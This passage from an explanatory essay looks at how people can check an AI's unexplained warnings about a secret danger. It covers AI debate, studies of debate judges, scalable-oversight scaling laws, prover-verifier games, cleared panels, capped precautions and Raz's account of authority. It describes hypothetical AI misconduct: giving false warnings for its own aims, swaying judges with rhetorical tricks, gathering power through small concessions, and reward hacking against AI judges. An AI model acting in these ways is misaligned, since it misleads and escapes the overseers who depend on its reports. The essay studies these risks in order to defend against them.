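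### A second AI that argues back

Another option is to show the secret to a second AI and reward it for exposing false warnings. If it still finds no flaw, that is evidence for the warning. The first AI in the original example gave 585 warnings, of which 90 were true. Suppose the second AI refutes 80% of the false ones and wrongly refutes 10% of the true ones. That leaves 81 true warnings and 99 false ones, so the chance that a surviving warning is true rises from 15.4% to 45%. If both AIs tend to miss the same errors and the second refutes only 20% of the false warnings, the chance rises only to 17%.

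Irving and colleagues proposed a version of this called debate in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a human or a weaker AI decides who is right. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth when a capable opponent is looking for mistakes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technological subjects. Judges chose between a true statement and a false one, both before and after reading the arguments. The table includes a comparison in which a single AI adviser argued for one answer, true or false.

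| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41% | 58% |
| One person, single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Group of people, debate and weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate helped people, while the single adviser did not, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar advantage for debate when people judged claims about COVID-19. But 58% is only a little better than guessing. The results for AI judges were mixed, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance. This is a serious problem for secret warnings, because a human judge would have to read the dangerous explanation and might not understand it. An AI judge could read it in a sealed system and release only a verdict, but debate doesn't reliably help AI judges.

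*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when debate helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. It tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. The stronger model proposed an answer, another copy of it criticised that answer, and the weaker model judged. Criticism helped in three pairs, mainly by stopping the judge from approving wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a wrong answer, and the judge tended to accept the critic's word without checking it. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, so long arguments may be unnecessary. A judge can check a computer program by working through an example, but may have no way to check a claim about a new chemical reaction.

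Judges are also open to manipulation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side used tricks such as needless jargon, extra length or faulty logic. The tricks moved judgements by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers used only tricks that had already influenced at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may be less misleading, but an AI trained to win would also select tricks that work.

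Oversight also becomes less reliable as the gap in ability grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) measured this gap with Elo ratings, which are used to compare chess players. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger chess player would score about 91%, debate let the weaker side supervise successfully 51.7% of the time. Three other oversight games succeeded between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time, and success fell further as the supervised systems became stronger. Training may help, as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that models trained through debate were less likely to exploit flaws in how an AI judge scored them.

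Prover-verifier games train a strong AI to write answers that a weaker one can reliably check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) found a trade-off between getting school mathematics problems right and making the solutions easy to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this trade-off by having one model solve the problem and another translate the solution into a checkable form. But unlike a zero-knowledge proof, these answers reveal their reasoning to the checker. Making the AI's explanation of the tanks easier to follow would also make it more useful to a poisoner if it leaked.

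### A small cleared panel

A few people with permission to see the secret could judge the warning for everyone else. Even if none of them can follow the AI's reasoning, they may still be able to test its conclusion. They could take the AI's instructions to a guarded site, clean one old tank by remote control and measure the gas. The result would be better evidence than any debate, whether or not the AI had aims of its own. Testing would not work for a warning that some experiment could start a pandemic, because the only conclusive test might start one.

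When a panel can't run a test, it has to rely on argument, and a persuasive AI could mislead it. Its members should come from different backgrounds and vote privately before discussion. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of similar judges, minorities with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected theirs. The reverse was true in diverse panels.

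The panel must also keep the secret. If each of five members has a 1% chance of leaking it in any year, the chance of at least one leak in ten years is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Adding members to the panel would bring more expertise but make a leak more likely. The panel would also need successors if the danger never went away.

### Cheap and reversible precautions

People could also limit the cost and duration of the precautions they take in response to unexplained warnings. Managers might set aside $500,000 a year for such warnings and end each precaution after 90 days unless a person renews it. A dishonest AI could then waste no more than $500,000 a year, even if the managers didn't know its bias. A limited budget also gives the AI a reason to save its warnings for the dangers it considers worst.

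The weakness is that some dangers have no cheap remedy. The new cleaning method costs $2 million, which this budget wouldn't cover. The plant could keep everyone out of the building during cleaning, but that would protect only its workers and not its neighbours, and people could guess from it that the danger is in the air.

It can also be hard to tell which precautions are reversible. An experiment can usually resume after a month's postponement, but not if its data has been deleted, and a month's delay to a vaccine could lead to deaths. An AI could also ask for many small concessions that together give it a lot of power, so people need to keep track of everything they have granted. They should refuse any request that would make the AI harder to supervise, however minor it is. If they turn off a log for even an afternoon, nobody can later recover what it would have recorded.

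### When it is reasonable to defer

The philosopher Joseph Raz developed an influential account of when one person should follow another's directions instead of their own judgement. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out Raz's three conditions:

- People would do better at what they already have reason to do by following the authority than by deciding for themselves.
- On this subject, getting the right result matters more than making one's own decision.
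- The authority bases its directions on the reasons that already apply to the people it directs.

An AI can meet the first condition even if most of its warnings are false. In the original example, a plant that heeds a warning spends $2 million to avoid an expected loss of $7.7 million, so it saves $5.7 million on average. A danger of lethal gas easily meets the second condition. The third condition excludes an AI that uses warnings to pursue its own aims, even if the results are good.

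The main difficulty is that an AI might meet all three conditions without anybody being able to tell. In *The Problem of Authority*, his 2006 revision of the theory, Raz answers that "to exist authorities must be knowable" (quoted by Kirby). People must be able to form a reliable belief that the authority is legitimate, after as much inquiry as the importance of the matter calls for. Kirby objects that this is inconsistent with other parts of Raz's work, which imply that an authority can be legitimate even if its subjects don't believe it is. Kirby argues that Raz needs the requirement to claim that people who obey are still relying on their own judgement, but that keeping it means giving up his support for governments that promote a good life among citizens who disagree about what that is.

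The requirement makes sense for an AI, whatever Raz should say about governments. Without it, managers could have a duty to obey an honest AI that they couldn't distinguish from a dishonest one. Under the requirement, they should defer only if they have evidence about the AI's reliability and motives that doesn't come from the AI itself, such as a guarded test of the tanks or an independent critic's failure to refute the warning.

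Managers who lack such evidence can still treat the warning as advice. In Raz's theory, an authority's direction replaces the reasons a person would otherwise weigh, while advice is another reason to weigh. A manager could decide that the possible loss justifies keeping people out of the building, or even paying for the new method, without agreeing to obey the AI's next warning.

Even an AI whose warnings are reliable may lack the authority to decide for a whole society. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's first condition doesn't capture what makes a democratic government legitimate. If so, an AI that judged dangers better than any parliament would still have no right to close a field of research by issuing a warning. It would have to persuade people who have that right, and they would have to answer to the public for a decision they could not explain.
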